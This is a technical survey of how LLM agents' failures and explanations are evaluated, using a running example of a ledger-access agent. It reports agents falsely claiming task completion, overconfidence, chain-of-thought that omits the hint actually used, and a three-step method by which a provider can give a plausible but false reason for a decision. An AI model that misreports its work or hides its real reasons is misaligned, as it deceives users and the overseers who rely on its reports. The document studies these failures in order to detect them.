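An agent may also say that it has completed a task when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and reports how often it occurred in 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench. In 616 of them (36%), the agent claimed completion in its last message. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, which may make false claims less likely. Because only one domain has this feature, Advani can't rule out other explanations.

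The problem also appeared on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. Some coding agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish these tasks. The agent had reported success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record.

False claims also occur in real use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 23% of the misaligned episodes Tang and colleagues found in 20,574 sessions with coding agents were inaccurate self-reports. Anthropic now scores its models on false completion claims.

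Advani asked five language models to distinguish false successes from real ones on tau2-bench. None had an AUC above 0.65, even though all of them saw the whole conversation and some also saw the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. Mohammadi's step judge did far better, probably because it had a short list of steps to check and each faulty run differed from a correct one by a single edit.

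A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the agent's last message did better than the judges, with an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If staff could review 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms.

Final outputs therefore contain some evidence of false success. But the classifier only learns which wording tends to accompany false claims, and that wording varies by domain. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUC fell below 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the AUC of a similar classifier to about 0.8, but labelling those examples requires someone to find out what really happened in each one.

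### Checking the final state

A state check directly tests an agent's claim that it has completed a task. For example, an evaluator can look in the payments database for a refund the agent says it made. This requires more access than reading the agent's replies, but it doesn't require a record of the agent's steps.

Of Mohammadi's 200 faulty runs with an unchanged reply, 75 ended with the wrong refund. A state check would flag all 75, but a judge that saw only the replies couldn't distinguish any of them from a clean run. The other 125 ended in the correct state, so detecting their faults requires a record of the steps.

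A state check can also find changes that the agent never mentioned. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct version, field by field, in 507 business tasks, which reveals duplicate support tickets, refunds on the wrong order and missing actions. In 30 of the tasks, it also grades the reply, because the database doesn't record whether the agent told the customer something it was required to say.

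Outside a benchmark, the evaluator usually has no correct version of the database to compare with the agent's result, but can still check the agent's claims against the real database. This check would catch a refund that the agent reported but never issued, but would miss one that the agent issued and reported accurately when it should have refused.

State checks can raise false alarms too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a change may not be visible immediately in a system with several copies of its data. If the access agent has just given Santos access to a folder, an out-of-date copy of the permissions would make the agent's reply look false. The evaluator should read the state again before recording a fault. The definition of a correct state can also be too narrow. In the run where the simulated customer ended the conversation,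 the new booking was within the airline's rules, but tau-bench would have marked the run as a failure because its correct final state was an unchanged database.

For the access agent, the main weakness of state checks is that many faults don't change any state. If the agent opens the wrong Maria Santos's profile, the client database stays the same. If it then refuses the request, the ledger's permissions also stay the same, just as they would after a correct refusal.

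False statements can also cause harm without changing the database. In one of Cao and colleagues' airline runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human representative, who could then have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The run received full marks because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged.

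## Tracing an early error through later steps

If the access agent opens the record of the wrong Maria Santos, each of its later steps can still be correct for that record. Something similar happened in the incident behind Pandey's cascading decision error. A pipeline identified clients from partial details and, with high confidence, picked a near-duplicate of the right one. It then fetched the wrong profile and applied the risk rules to it. Every step passed its own validation checks. The team took several days to find the fault, and noticed it only through unusual spikes in later decisions.

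For Santos's request, the checks might look like this:

| Step | Result | Check on that step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the client | The other Maria Santos's record | Passes: the record exists and the name matches |
| Fetch the profile | Her profile | Passes: the profile belongs to that record |
| Score the risk | High | Passes: the score follows from the profile |
| Apply the rules | Refuse | Passes: the policy refuses high scores |
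| Write the reply | A refusal that cites risk | Passes: the reason matches the rule |

The final output looks coherent because everything behind it comes from the same record. Pandey calls this the coherence illusion. The profile, the score and the refusal would agree whichever client the first step had picked, so their agreement should not reassure a reviewer that the client is the right one. A useful check is to compare a later result with the original request, such as the email address in the profile with the one Santos gave.

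Repeating a request and taking the majority answer helps only if the mistake is occasional. Suppose the first step picks the wrong record 20% of the time, independently on each run. The majority answer from five runs will be wrong only 6% of the time. But if the right and wrong records look so alike that the agent picks the wrong one 95% of the time, the majority will be wrong more than 99% of the time. All five runs will also agree more often (77% of the time, compared with 33%), so an evaluator who treats agreement as a sign of reliability will trust the agent more when it is usually wrong.

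### Pandey's cascade score

Pandey's framework looks for cascades in the confidence scores of the steps. Let c₁, …, c_N be these scores, each between 0 and 1, and let τ be a threshold. A propagation failure occurs when a step before the last has a score below τ and passes its result on anyway. The coherence illusion score, CIS, is the average confidence of all steps after the first propagation failure, or 0 if there is none. With c̄ as the average confidence of all the steps, the cascade score is

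cascade score = c̄ − 0.5 × CIS.

In one of Pandey's simulated pipelines, the first step has a confidence of 0.31 and the other four average 0.875. The calculation is:

1. c̄ = (0.31 + 4 × 0.875)/5 = 0.762
2. CIS = 0.875
3. cascade score = 0.762 − 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.32

However, Pandey reports a score of 0.462. The other pipelines with a weak step show the same kind of discrepancy.

| Pipeline | Average confidence | CIS | Score from the formula | Published score |
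|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weak step | 0.906 | 0 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| Step 1 at 0.31 | 0.762 | 0.875 | 0.32 | 0.462 |
| Step 2 at 0.28 | 0.764 | 0.887 | 0.32 | 0.464 |
| Step 1 at 0.30 and step 3 at 0.29 | 0.650 | 0.738 | 0.28 | 0.350 |

In all three pipelines with a weak step, the published score is exactly the average confidence minus 0.3. Pandey's code therefore seems to have subtracted a fixed penalty, in which case the illusion score had no effect on the result.

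The published formula wouldn't work well either. If the first of five steps is weak and the later ones have an average confidence of d, the score is

(c₁ + 4d)/5 − 0.5d = 0.2c₁ + 0.3d,

which rises as the later steps become more confident. In the example, suppose the later steps had taken the doubtful match into account and reported an average confidence of 0.5. The score would fall from 0.32 to 0.21, even though this pipeline handles the doubt better. The formula penalises later confidence only if the first weak step is the third or fourth of the five. It would be better to report the weak step and the confidence that follows it separately.

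Pandey's descriptions of both measures also don't match the formulas. In the text, a propagation failure is a step that turns a low-confidence input into a high-confidence output, and the illusion score compares the pipeline's internal consistency with its actual correctness. But the formula for the illusion score contains no measure of correctness. Pandey gives correctness in the example as 0.41 and reports a gap of 0.35, which is the average confidence of all five steps minus 0.41. Calculating this gap requires knowing which decisions were right.

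Even a corrected formula would have missed the incident that motivated the metric, because the metric flags only low-confidence steps and the incident began with a high-confidence mistake. If the access agent reports a confidence of 0.93 for the wrong Maria Santos, and about 0.9 for each later step, the metric registers no propagation failure and the score is about 0.9. The correct match could produce the same numbers, so no formula based on them alone could distinguish the two cases. Pandey's experiment doesn't include this case, because all its faulty pipelines contain a step with a confidence of 0.31 or less.

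### How well confidence predicts failure

Step confidence could still be useful if mistakes usually came with lower scores, but the evidence from language-model agents gives little support for this, especially for scores reported early in a run.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions and state their confidence at each step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The confidence scores at that point also did little to separate runs that would succeed from runs that would fail, with an average AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.85 at the last step.

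If a monitor had flagged every run whose confidence was below 80% at the halfway point, about 68% of the flagged runs would have failed, only slightly more than the average failure rate of 62%. If it had applied the same rule at the last step, 95% of the flagged runs would have failed, but it would have caught only 46% of the failures.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early scores partly to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained a phrase such as "let me try a different approach", so an early score often applied to a search the agent later abandoned. Early confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects and agents changed direction less often. The AUC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. The access agent can't change direction because its steps run in a fixed order, so its early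 scores may also be more informative than a research agent's.

More capable models were overconfident too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of early 2026 on 100 coding tasks. For each task, one agent wrote a patch and another agent based on the same model estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

| Model | Average estimate after seeing the patch | Actual success rate |
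|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Doubts that arose during a run were also poor evidence of failure. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones.

One of Kaddour and colleagues' examples closely resembles the coherence illusion. An agent that had seen only the task and the existing code estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. Another agent saw the finished patch, found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch was wrong. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the share of failed tasks that received an estimate of at least 70% from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by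 about the same amount, so it didn't make the patches easier to tell apart.

An agent can also misread its later results as confirmation. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, describes an agent that declared its pipeline "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline it was trying to beat. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training instead of questioning their initial approach.

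An average over all steps can hide errors in an agent's confidence at individual steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, had an open model from 2024 answer 300 questions and estimate at each step how likely its final answer was to be right. At the first step, the estimates were 17 percentage points too low on average. At the sixth, they were 32 points too high, though only 15 runs lasted that long. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, gave less accurate estimates than a simple statistical model that used only the step number.

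#### Combining the scores of several steps

Accurate confidence scores for individual steps don't necessarily give an accurate score for the whole run. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose two steps both depend on a single coin flip. If both steps need heads, a confidence of 0.5 is correct for each, and multiplying the scores gives 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step needs tails instead, each score is still 0.5, but the run never succeeds.

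More generally, if the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855. Small errors of this kind can add up to a large one over many steps.

The definition of success at a step also matters. If the access agent has the wrong client record, a confidence of 0.9 in the second step may be accurate as the chance that it fetched the right profile for that record, but it is far too high as the chance that the profile belongs to the person who made the request. Pandey's metric doesn't distinguish between these meanings, so it can count a reasonable score as part of an illusion.

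#### Getting better scores

Training can make confidence scores more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small model to match its confidence at each step to the outcome of the run. The AUC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. The trained model mostly learned to recognise difficult tasks, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An evaluator with white-box access can also use the model's activations. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found that activations predicted success better than signals from the generated text in three small open models.

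The confidence scores in the access agent's first step may come from a record-matching program instead of a language model, but they still need checking. Suppose 2% of requests involve clients with near-duplicate records, and the agent matches 60% of these requests correctly and 99% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 98%, so a confidence of 0.98 on every match would look well calibrated, but it would be 38 percentage points too high for clients with near-duplicate records. The company should therefore compare confidence with accuracy separately for this group, using requests for which it knows the right client.

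### Finding the step that caused a failure

Once the company knows that the agent should have let Santos in, it still has to find the step to repair, a problem researchers call failure attribution. This is difficult for long runs because a single early decision may cause a run with hundreds of steps to fail, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out.

The answer depends partly on how one defines the cause. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error makes the system fail. In the Santos case, that is the client match. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. They would blame the fourth step if it was supposed to compare email addresses before applying the rules and didn't, because the agent could still have recovered until then. The company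 would probably want to fix both steps.

*DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing errors, uses a language model to consider whether each suspect step could have gone right and whether the run would then have succeeded. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and reports the resulting count at step 19. DeFA attributes the failure to step 16, which matches the human label.

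Because the run has only five steps, the access company can test this directly by putting the right client record into the failed run and repeating the later steps with a dummy ledger. If the agent now grants access, the wrong record caused the refusal. Replacing the profile in the second step would also change the decision, so the company should start with the earliest step.

#### What the records add

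TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, measures how much the available records affect failure attribution. It contains 220 failed runs from three systems: two general-purpose teams of agents and one coding agent. The judge in the main test was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It had tools for reading individual steps and received the correct answer to the task or, for coding tasks, the test results.

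Chen and colleagues then removed the model inputs, the metadata or both. The metadata included the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design. The judge could always read the steps' outputs.

| Records available besides step outputs | Responsible component named | Decisive step named |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
| Inputs only | 57% | 23% |
| Metadata only | 56% | 19% |
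| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues say that full records improve accuracy by "up to 76%". This is a relative gain, as the judge's accuracy in naming the right step rose from 17% to 30%. Even with full records, the judge named the wrong step in 70% of the runs. They also conclude that full records matter more for naming the step than for naming the component, because the relative gain for components was only 22%. In percentage points, however, the gains were almost equal, at 13 for steps and 12 for components.

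Errors at the start of a run can be especially hard to locate. In Magentic-One, one of the general-purpose systems, the judge identified the decisive step in 52% of runs when that step was in the last third, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. Most of this system's failures began early. The other two systems showed no such pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One's long cycles of exploration and replanning delay the visible effects of an early mistake.

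A wrong prediction of the error step may be far from the correct one. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) measured this distance on the Who&When benchmark using a small model. On the harder part, many predicted steps were more than 30 steps from the labelled one.

A production evaluator is likely to do worse than the table shows, because the correct answer is often unknown. Without that answer, the judge's accuracy fell to 26% for steps and 59% for components. Newer models may do better, but *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) still describes the results of simply asking a model as poor.

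#### Re-running from a suspect step

Chen and colleagues also tested whether re-running part of the task would help. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. The researchers replayed the run up to each suspect step, changed its input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved.

This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 runs. Component accuracy rose by less than one point. The researchers stopped after three steps because random variation and unrelated faults often affect later steps. A successful re-run therefore shows that the correction helped within those three steps, but not that the whole run would have succeeded.

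#### When experts disagree

The TraceElephant labels are uncertain. Three experts labelled the runs, and Chen and colleagues measured their initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the decisive step. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

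In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the disagreements between expert annotators. Three experts independently labelled every step of 289 runs, and they differed on which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another might consider this reasonable and blame a later step.

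A benchmark that accepts only one answer marks many reasonable answers as wrong, according to In and colleagues. If they are right, TraceElephant's 30% understates how useful the judge would be to a developer. The same researchers found that models asked several times could identify many of the steps that different experts had named. A company could also ask a model several times and have staff review the steps it names most often.

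### Testing each component separately

Companies can avoid some of this tracing by testing each component separately. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* for an agent that takes food and drink orders. Their suite had 238 cases in 19 groups, nearly all of which tested a single component, such as the rule for rejecting off-topic requests. The tests covered only parts of the agent that work without a language model, so almost the entire suite ran in about 2.4 seconds.

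The researchers then broke seven components, one at a time. For six of them, the whole suite's pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, while the pass rate of the component's own tests fell by 25 to 91 points. The table shows three of these six and the seventh, which behaved differently.

| Broken component | Drop in whole suite | Drop in its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting off-topic requests | 1.7 points | 36 points |
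| Detecting the customer's intent | 4.2 points | 25 points |
| Splitting an order into smaller tasks | 5.9 points | 91 points |
| Matching words to menu items | 26.5 points | 95 points |

A total can hide a local fault. When the researchers disabled the rule for off-topic requests, four of its 11 tests failed. That is 36% of the rule's tests but only 1.7% of the 238 tests in the suite. A manager watching the total could easily mistake this for ordinary variation.

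The fault in matching menu items spread much further because many other components use the result. It caused 63 failures, only 20 of them in the component's own tests. This is similar to a wrong client match. The group with the highest failure rate therefore isn't always the source of the fault. Here, every test in a small group of allergy-related safety tests failed, a slightly higher failure rate than in the broken component's own tests.

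The broken component's own tests failed, as the researchers had designed them to. Scores for most of the other groups barely changed, which is more informative because it made the fault easier to locate. The 1.7-point drop in the total depends on how many tests each component has, so it isn't an estimate of how many more customers would have had a bad experience.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two real faults from the agent's history, and neither caused any test to fail. In another incident, a change to the agent's safeguards stopped it from placing about half the orders that customers had explicitly confirmed. A language-model judge's overall score barely changed, and people found the fault by reading conversations. The component responsible had no tests. The suite marks such components as "uncovered" instead of giving them a perfect score, so developers can at least see the gap.

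To test the access agent, the company could write requests from clients with near-duplicate records and check which record the first step picks. This would catch a wrong match even if the agent reported it with high confidence. People need to write the correct answers for these tests, because a test that only compares the agent with its earlier behaviour would miss a mistake that was there from the start.

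### When one fault hides others

Records from inside an agent may be uninformative if a more basic fault affects every run. In an extreme case, Boston and colleagues studied an auditing system that processed sets of financial documents for 100 fictional companies. Each set was processed once when the documents contained no errors and once with a single deliberate error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched quantity. Automatic monitors had access to internal measurements, including how completely the system extracted each document's fields and how long each stage took, but their alerts were indistinguishable between runs with and without an error.

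Two integration faults hid the errors. The system treated every document as an invoice, so it looked for the wrong fields in purchase orders, bank statements and other documents. The step meant to compare related documents received none of them and reported "pass" every time. The monitor that checked extracted fields raised about 46 alerts per run, whether or not the documents contained an error.

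An evaluator who saw only the comparison step's output would have found a long list of passes, but the step's model input would have shown that there was nothing to compare. The access agent could have the same problem if its fourth step checked the client's email address but never received the original request.

Boston and colleagues tested only rule-based and statistical monitors, so their result doesn't rule out detection by someone who compared the documents directly. They also expect complete masking only when the underlying fault affects every document in the same way. If the system mishandled only long documents, for example, errors in short ones might still be detectable.

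Their monitors also produced a false lead. One monitor reported missing documents in all 220 runs, generating 220 of the 243 alerts that the system sent to people for investigation. The test set-up had counted hidden files created by macOS as documents, so the monitor expected 20 documents when there were only 10. A fault that appears in every run may therefore lie in the monitoring or the test data, and engineers should check these before changing the agent.

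## Testing whether an explanation matches the decision

Even when every step of a run works and the decision is right, the reason the agent gives can be false. In a risk-scoring system that Pandey describes, the model correctly flagged high-risk requests, but the software that explained its decisions repeatedly attributed them to geography. The real cause was account behavior, which was correlated with geography. As a result, compliance reports recorded a false cause and engineers debugged the wrong input. Measuring accuracy could not have revealed the problem, because the decisions were correct. The team found it by changing the geography value and seeing that the prediction barely changed.

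Pandey considers a correct decision with a wrong reason more dangerous in regulated settings than a wrong decision with a correct reason. That surely depends on the decision, since giving the wrong person access to a ledger may do more harm than a misleading audit note. But wrong reasons can also do harm, because people act on them. If the access agent tells Maria Santos that her risk level is too high when her contract has expired, she will try to lower her risk level instead of renewing her contract.

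### The perturbation check

Pandey's check treats an explanation as a prediction. If geography drove the decision, changing it should change the decision. The check has five steps:

1. List the inputs that the explanation names and the weight it gives each.
2. Record the model's original prediction.
3. Replace one named input with a baseline value, such as zero, and run the model again with everything else unchanged.
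4. Record how far the prediction moved, restore the input and repeat with the next one.
5. Compare the order of the claimed weights with the order of the measured changes.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, r, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Pandey rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

consistency score = (r + 1)/2.

The check flags an explanation if this score is below 0.5 and the top-ranked input moves the prediction by less than 0.05.

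Pandey tested the check on a simulated risk model that weighted transaction velocity (how fast an account makes transactions) at 0.55, device age at 0.35 and geography at 0.05. The table shows the results for three explanations of the model's decisions. The third column gives the score recomputed from the formula, assuming three inputs and no ties.

| Explanation | Published score | Score from the formula | Effect of removing the top-ranked input | Flagged? |
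|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.907 | 1 | 0.451 (velocity) | No |
| Geography first | 0.357 | 0.25 or 0 | 0.036 (geography) | Yes |
| Geography second | 0.901 | 0.75 | 0.451 (velocity) | No |

The published scores don't fit the formula. If K is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's claimed and measured rank, then

r = 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)).

With three inputs, r can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the score can only be 1, 0.75, 0.25 or 0. The model may have had a fourth input, since the three weights add up to 0.95, but then every score would be a multiple of 0.1. The correct order should also score 1 however many inputs there are. Pandey calls the statistic a "Pearson rank correlation", so the code may have correlated the weights instead of their ranks. That could produce scores like these, but Pandey doesn't list the weights each explanation claimed.

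The difference matters for the third explanation, which ranks geography above the age of the device, even though the device's age has seven times the weight. The published score drops by only 0.006 for this mistake, whereas the formula would subtract 0.25, but neither score triggers the flag.

The flag also becomes less sensitive as the number of inputs grows. Suppose an explanation puts an irrelevant input first and lists all the others in the right order. The irrelevant input is K − 1 places too high and each of the others is one place too low, so Σd² = (K − 1)² + (K − 1) = K(K − 1), and

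consistency score = 1 − 3/(K + 1).

This is 0.25 for three inputs, 0.5 for five and 0.73 for ten. With five or more inputs, the check would therefore never flag this explanation, even though its main reason had no effect. A better check would flag any explanation whose main reason has no measurable effect.

If the agent's decisions vary by chance, confirming that a reason matters a lot takes far fewer runs than showing that it hardly matters. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a rise in approvals from 50% to 95% takes about 12 runs of each version, while detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560.

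### When changing one input misleads

The result depends on the replacement value. Pandey's figures are what a simple weighted sum would give if velocity averaged 0.82 and geography 0.72, since 0.55 × 0.82 = 0.451 and 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.036. Suppose the evaluator replaced each value with that of a typical approved account instead of zero, using 0.80 for velocity and 0.22 for geography. Velocity's effect would then be 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.011 and geography's 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, so geography would rank higher. Both results are correct, because velocity contributes more to the score while geography explains more of the difference from a typical approved account.

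A zero or blank input can also affect the model's decision. For example, an account with no transactions is dormant, which may itself be a warning sign, and a language model may refuse because a contract field is blank.

Changing only one of several correlated inputs can produce a case that could never occur. If an evaluator sets an account's age to zero days but leaves its 5,000 past logins in place, the model's reaction is weak evidence of how it treats real accounts. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that methods that shuffle an input's values across many cases and measure the loss of accuracy can give highly misleading results when inputs depend on one another. Replacing a value in a single case can create the same impossible combinations.

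One remedy is to swap values only between cases that are otherwise similar, a method called conditional permutation. In simulations, *TRIP* (2025) found that ordinary shuffling gave correlated inputs much higher importance scores than conditional permutation did, but the two methods gave similar scores for independent inputs.

However, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out, this remedy changes what the score means. Suppose a model adds a × X to its prediction, where X is an input with a standard normal distribution and a correlation of ρ with one other input. Ordinary shuffling changes the prediction by an average squared amount of 2a². If the two inputs are jointly normal, conditional permutation changes it by

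2a²(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.9, this is only 19% as much, although the model uses X exactly as before. The conditional score measures what X adds beyond the other input, so it can mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses nationality. If a person's address and language almost determine their nationality, the score could be close to zero even for a model that uses nationality directly.

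*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends interpreting dependent inputs jointly. Changing geography and velocity together would show that at least one matters, but not which. In Pandey's case, only the separate change showed that the explanation was false, so evaluators should test both joint and separate changes and check that the altered cases are plausible.

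#### Two sufficient causes

The check can also reject a true explanation. Suppose the access policy refuses anyone with an expired contract or a high risk score, and Santos has both.

| Contract | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | High | Refuse |
| Renewed | High | Refuse |
| Expired | Low | Refuse |
| Renewed | Low | Grant |

Changing either input alone has no effect, so the check would suggest that neither the contract nor the risk score mattered. The rank correlation is undefined because every measured effect is zero. Changing both inputs at once reveals the cause, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size.

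A test that takes less work starts with a request the agent approves and adds one reason at a time. If adding either an expired contract or a high risk score causes a refusal, each is sufficient. Removing one of them from a request that has both would not show this, because the other would still cause a refusal. However, adding one reason at a time misses reasons that matter only in combination. If the agent refuses only when an unfamiliar device and a new location occur together, adding one of them changes nothing, but removing one from a refused request reverses the decision. Running both tests covers both situations.

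Even a true reason can be incomplete. If the agent tells Santos only about her risk score, she may get it lowered and then be refused again because of her contract.

### What a user can test from outside

With query access, Santos's employer can run the perturbation check only on inputs it controls, such as her device or email address. It can't edit the agent's hidden instructions, retrieved policy documents or memory of earlier requests.

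The employer can't hold the agent's other inputs fixed while changing one. A new email address, for example, may lead the agent to a different client record, which brings a different profile and risk score. If the decision changes, the employer can't tell whether the address mattered in itself or only because it led to another record. The agent may also treat repeated attempts as suspicious, which would raise the risk score.

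A yes-or-no decision also hides partial effects. Suppose the agent refuses requests with a risk score above 0.60, and Santos's score is 0.90, of which 0.25 comes from her unfamiliar device. Using a familiar device would lower her score to 0.65, but the agent would still refuse her request, so the device would seem irrelevant to someone who saw only the decisions. With step access, the company can see the score fall. With input access, it can also keep the profile, documents and memory the same while it changes the device.

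### The bouncer problem

A provider may also give false reasons on purpose. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a remote decision service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them a different reason. They prove that a person who receives only one explanation can't detect the lie.

In their model, a decision can depend on legitimate inputs, L, and on inputs that the provider doesn't want to admit using, D. These may be illegal grounds or business secrets. The provider deceives the user in three steps:

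1. Compute the real decision from L and D.
2. Construct a second rule that uses only L and gives the same decision for this person.
3. Return the real decision with an explanation of the second rule.

A suitable second rule always exists because it only has to match one decision. The simplest would refuse anyone with exactly this person's legitimate inputs and admit everyone else. Few people would accept that as an explanation, so Le Merrer and Trédan also show how to build more plausible rules from decision trees.

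Suppose the access agent refuses Santos because of her nationality but tells her that accounts less than six months old can't open ledgers. Her account is three months old and the agent refused her, so the explanation fits the facts she can check. But she can't tell whether the agent refuses everyone else whose account is that new.

Comparing several explanations can expose the lie. If the service really uses D, there must be two possible people with the same L who get different decisions. Both explanations are based only on L, so both apply to both people, yet one implies a refusal and the other an approval. For example, a colleague of another nationality whose account is also three months old might get access to the ledger. Groups that investigate discrimination at clubs similarly send people who differ only in the suspected characteristic.

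Correcting the stated problem is a weaker test. Suppose Santos waits until her account is a year old and tries again, and the agent refuses, this time citing her temporary contract. The new reason doesn't contradict the first explanation, even though it looks evasive, because a new account and a temporary contract could each be enough for a refusal. To disprove the first explanation, she needs a case where the agent grants access to someone with a new account.

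Le Merrer and Trédan simulated a user looking for such contradictions in a neural network's credit decisions and concluded that the user is unlikely to spot the deception in practice. Pooling explanations from several people helps because the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of people. If one pair in 10,000 is contradictory and pairs are roughly independent, 10 people have less than a 0.5% chance of finding a contradiction, but 100 people have about a 39% chance. Santos's employer could therefore learn more by collecting its staff's refusals and approvals than by studying any one reply.

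A contradiction doesn't prove that the provider lied, because an agent that decides partly at random may treat two identical people differently, or the agent's policy may have changed between their requests. The proof also assumes that the user sees only decisions and explanations, so it doesn't apply to an auditor who can inspect the model and its inputs. This is one reason Le Merrer and Trédan call for explanations that providers can prove, perhaps by cryptographic means.

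### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a second kind of explanation. Because the model produces this reasoning on the way to its decision, it may seem more trustworthy than a reason given afterwards. Researchers call it faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation.

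An indirect test reverses the perturbation check by starting from a known cause. The researcher plants a cue and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint.

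The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied widely by type of hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options.

| Source of the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
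| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer the grading software expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The lowest figure is a concern for agents with memory. If the access agent refuses Santos today because it remembers refusing her last week, it may well cite other grounds in its reasoning.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and asked a panel of three models about the remaining cases. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% for the first method, and a rate of 97.3% for the professor's opinion, compared with 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by the first method and first by the second. Detecting that a model mentioned the professor is easier than judging whether it relied on the professor.

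Acknowledgment rates also vary between studies. According to Young, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the hosted model had changed.

Young's method may understate faithfulness because it compares only one run with the hint and one without. Some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, and in those cases reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is not unfaithful.

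A keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they know, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed most of the references.

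#### When the reasoning isn't needed

A model is more likely to write out its real reasoning when it can't solve the task without doing so. Emmons and colleagues note that on easy tasks, the text may be a justification unrelated to the actual computation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment that used models' activations to show that they can settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that doesn't contribute to it.

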